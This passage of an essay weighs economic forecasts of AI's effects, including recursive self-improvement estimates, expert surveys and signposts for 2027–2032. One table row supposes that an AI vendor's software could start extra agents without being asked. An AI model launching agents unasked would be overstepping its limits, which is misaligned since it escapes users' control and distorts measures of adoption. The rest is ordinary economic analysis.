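| Capital replaces labour easily | The measure of substitution was close to the borderline | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew by only 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio was flat or falling | Negative |
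| Computing and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity | Negative |

Even the positive results pointed to a distant date. At the rate since 2000, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100.

The tests suit this question because they concern growth itself, not the investment and reorganization that any platform brings. But some could give false alarms, because market power or rising property values can also increase capital's share of income. A good part of the recent rise in that share may come from housing or measurement errors.

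The substitution test could also miss a real acceleration. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour can be poor substitutes at any given moment, yet growth still becomes explosive because accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. An economist who measured substitution before the change would wrongly rule out explosive growth. Productivity and capital's share of income are therefore safer to track.

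### AI's share of research work

AI could raise growth for longer than electricity did if it made research faster. The tasks left to people matter more for this forecast than the share of tasks AI performs, because they limit how fast a project can go. If AI did 70% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. This happens if:

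return to research × research gain from better AI × AI's gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points to that score. The product of the return, the points added and the gain in research productivity per point therefore exceeds 1 only if each point raises productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

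The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is about 4%.

The threshold is also uncertain, which makes this comparison less reassuring. The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year dates from 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. If the newer estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below 9%. If research effort is growing faster than that, the threshold rises again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research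 computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company publishes what share of its research budget goes to computing for AI coding.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track such figures, including the capital share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. These would be harder to exaggerate than employees' estimates of their own productivity.

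Faster AI research may not make the whole economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving code whose results a computer can check, from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI could become much better at the narrow abilities while the broad ones lag behind. Progress might also come in a spurt. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, and any further saving has to come from the other step. A forecaster should therefore look for both faster AI research and faster productivity growth in industries unrelated to software.

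### Whether AI can do the redesign itself

Factories needed about four decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because people had to invent new layouts, persuade owners and train workers. Electric motors could not help with that work, but an AI agent might be able to study a firm's records, propose a new procedure, write the software for it and test it on past cases. If so, the delay could shrink from decades to years.

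A shorter delay would have a large effect on growth. Suppose reorganization eventually raises output by 30%. That adds 0.9% a year if it takes 30 years, and 5.4% a year if it takes five. Growth would fall back afterwards unless AI kept finding further improvements, so a fast redesign alone would look like a transformation for a few years without being one.

People still seem to do much of this work. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology notes that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, much as Detroit Edison's engineers once visited factories. The trial in which start-ups gained from workshops on reorganization also suggests that they did not learn how to reorganize from access to leading models alone.

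The best signal would be how long established firms take to redesign a procedure, compared across groups that start in different years. If firms starting in 2030 need half the time and half the outside help of those starting in 2027, AI may be doing more of the redesign. Procedures should be compared with others of similar difficulty, and some of the speedup may come from firms copying each other. Even capable agents can't settle which department is liable for a mistake or persuade a regulator to change a rule, so a large part of the delay could remain.

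### The cost-share forecast and its critics

Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, the smallest of the well-known ones, applies the cost-share benchmark to the tasks that AI affects. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the midpoint of Acemoglu's estimates as 1.25% extra GDP over ten years, or 0.12% a year, and compares it with a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7%.

Some replies to Acemoglu keep his method but change the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people using AI for consulting, data analysis and management tasks were 81% more productive. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by a further 8%. By the fifth year, a task would take about 36% of the time it takes without AI. Using these savings in a task-share calculation gives productivity growth of about 20% over a decade, 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

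The gap between the two shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs. The 20% estimate is probably too high on its own assumptions, because it treats automation as profitable wherever it is possible and applies savings from selected office tasks to much of the economy. It also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, so it is a forecast for a cost reducer. Spread over ten years, it amounts to about 1.8% a year, well short of a transformation.

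Another reply is that the method leaves out AI's effect on innovation. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery (2026), a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel treated AI as an invention that improves the process of invention. The resulting estimate is that AI will add as much as one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe. It extrapolates from recent investment in software and other intangibles, so it would be too high if that investment turned out to be a temporary boom.

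Omissions can also make the small estimate too large. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that adding up tasks ignores AI's effect on society's stock of knowledge, which could shrink if people stop learning things that AI can do for them.

### Slow diffusion or rapid acceleration

In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be about as important as electricity and to spread gradually. They separate four stages: developing models, building products, learning to use them, and changing organizations and laws. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better models remove only some of those limits. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although modern equipment exists and doing without it is costly. Kapoor and Narayanan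 (2026) cite the same limits to explain why they doubt that AI will displace workers quickly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI that automates AI research and then improves very quickly. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

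The group's reasoning about timing is easy to reproduce. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. The gain doubles every five months. When programmers become 20 times as fast, a gain of 19, a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which is the time from mid-2026 to the spring of 2028.

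Small changes in these inputs move the date by years. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, full automation of coding would take 33 months. If the gain doubles every ten months, it would take 42 months. A METR study found a current speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up. The step from automated coding to a transformed economy is much harder to extrapolate because nobody has data on it.

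The group expects enormous change even if governments slow AI down. In its later scenario, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a treaty postpones superintelligence until 2040, but only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### What the forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10:

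| Impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore thought an impact greater than electricity's was as likely as a comparable one. Their average rating had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months.

The panel has underestimated technical progress so far. In April the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in the third week of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes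 problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes OpenAI's credit for the method. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

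Economists are more cautious about what such progress would do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance and expected GDP and productivity to stay near their trends until 2030. Even with rapid progress, they expected growth of only about 4% a year by 2050. They disagreed mainly about how much highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about when it would arrive. Surprising results in mathematics should therefore change their economic forecasts less than one might expect.

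Converting these forecasts to a common scale shows how far apart they are. The table assumes that growth without AI would be 2% a year:

| Forecast | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, midpoint | 1.25% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% |
| Haskel, United States | about 10% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | about 20% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid (4% a year) | about 21% |
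| Lower scenario for human-level AI (18% a year) | about 330% |
| Higher scenario for human-level AI (30% a year) | over 1,000% |

The last two rows come from scenarios in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Some rows measure productivity and others GDP, but that matters much less than the jump from 21% to 330%. The top five forecasts treat AI as a tool that firms use, while the last two assume that it can replace most workers, including those who improve AI.

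### Evidence each side would accept

Kapoor and Narayanan say that even an impressive new model should not weaken their case, because their claim is about adoption. That makes their view hard to test with benchmarks. But they agreed on a test with the *AI 2027* forecasters in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Their view has failed if AI that matches top people at virtually everything is developed and deployed within a decade. They also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without human help.

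They have also made narrower predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction has held up so far. A graph discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* seems to show that in May 2026 the best models were close to the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, but far behind its professionals. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that the professionals still beat individual bots. It cautions against trusting studies that claim otherwise, because their tests used questions whose answers were already known and could have leaked to the models.

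Both groups also predicted in the joint statement that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem more than two years before then, although it is unclear how independent the discovery was because the method is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan could also reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that their argument depends on how fast AI changes the economy, not on what it can discover.

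The rapid-acceleration side has given dates against which its forecasts can be checked. The three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed the joint statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for human-level AI. Their method also implies an earlier test, since the forecast would weaken if programmers' gains from AI stopped doubling every few months. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date would be weak evidence against them if governments had slowed the work.

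Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 can be checked first. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes counting it as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of the things the prediction implies, such as automating virtually all AI research. That result would be evidence against the shortest timelines but would barely weaken a forecast for the 2030s.

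Acemoglu's method also implies a test. If AI is a cost reducer, productivity in the industries that use it most should rise by about as much as their affected tasks and measured savings predict. Gains several times larger across many firms, compared with similar firms that use little AI, would be evidence against that view. A single year of strong national productivity growth would not be, because too many other things affect it.

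### Signposts for 2027 to 2032

A signpost needs a source, a threshold and a date, all set before the result is known. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which models a financial crisis caused by rapid AI adoption, is a useful template. It lists eleven predictions and gives each an indicator, a data source and a result that would prove it false.

The thresholds below are judgements, since no one has tested them on earlier technologies. These signposts help to separate a platform from a cost reducer:

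| Signpost and source | Latest value | Threshold | Outcome it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-using firms that do more than help staff with existing tasks (Census Bureau's long questionnaire) | At most 34%, winter 2025–26 | 50% by 2029 | Platform if reached, cost reducer if still near 34% | Firms may call small changes redesign, and the Bureau has replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" |
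| Business users who run several AI agents at once (OpenAI) | At most about 6%, June 2026 | 25% by 2028 | Platform | OpenAI sells agents, and its software could start extra ones without being asked |
| Time spent checking AI's work, as a share of time saved (Workday) | 37% to 40% | Under 20% by 2029, at the same firms | Platform if reached, cost reducer if unchanged | Staff may stop checking even if the work is no better |
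| Extra jobs at new workplaces in exposed industries (official job data) | 0.24 points, with a standard error of 1.91 | Two standard errors above zero by 2030 | Platform | The industry list is due for revision in 2027, which may break the series |
| Growth of labour productivity (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 | An average of 3% a year for 2027–2031 | Electricity-sized platform | Recoveries from recessions raise it, and later revisions may change it |

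The productivity threshold is close to the 3.1% a year that American factories achieved between 1919 and 1953. That is a high bar for a whole economy, so missing it would be weak evidence against a platform. Suppose 60% of electricity-sized platforms would reach it by then, compared with 10% of cost reducers. Reaching it would multiply the odds of a platform by six (60% ÷ 10%), while missing it would cut them only by a little over half (40% ÷ 90% = 0.44).

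The next set separates an electricity-sized effect from a transformative one:

| Signpost and source | Latest value | Threshold | Outcome it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | Trend of about 2% a year | 5% in two successive years by 2032, outside a recovery | Transformative | Building data centres raises it, and so could a new way of adjusting AI prices for quality |
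| Capital's share of income (Bureaus of Economic Analysis and Labor Statistics) | About 40% in 2015, rising by nearly half a point a year | Up by more than one point a year for 2027–2031 | Transformative, if GDP growth also rises | Market power, housing and rules for counting the income of the self-employed |
| Research gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (company surveys) | About 9% | 15% in two successive yearly estimates by 2030 | Faster AI progress, and so transformative if it spreads | Staff overestimate their gains, and Epoch AI may change the index |
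| Full automation of AI research (company reports and outside auditors) | Not yet | 1 July 2027 for the shortest forecasts, the end of 2030 for others | Rapid acceleration | A company could define research as coding alone |
| Time for established firms to redraw a procedure around AI (a new survey) | No data | Half the 2027 figure by 2031 | Transformative, if growth also rises | Later firms may choose easier procedures or copy others |

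The GDP threshold is above the 4% that economists expect even if AI progresses rapidly, so reaching it would surprise them too. The list omits labour force participation because it would be hard to interpret by 2030. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. Economists' forecasts for 2030 in the rapid scenario range from 54.7% to 62.3%, so a small change would be consistent with almost any view. An ageing population will also lower the rate regardless of AI.

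Each signpost also needs a rule for changes in definition. A forecaster who in mid-2025 had set a threshold of 15% for AI use among American employers would have seen it passed that November, when the Census Bureau rewrote its question and the rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The rule could be to count a threshold as reached only if the old and new questions overlap long enough to compare them, or if the series passes the threshold by more than the size of the break. If neither is possible, the forecaster should drop the signpost and leave the forecast unchanged.
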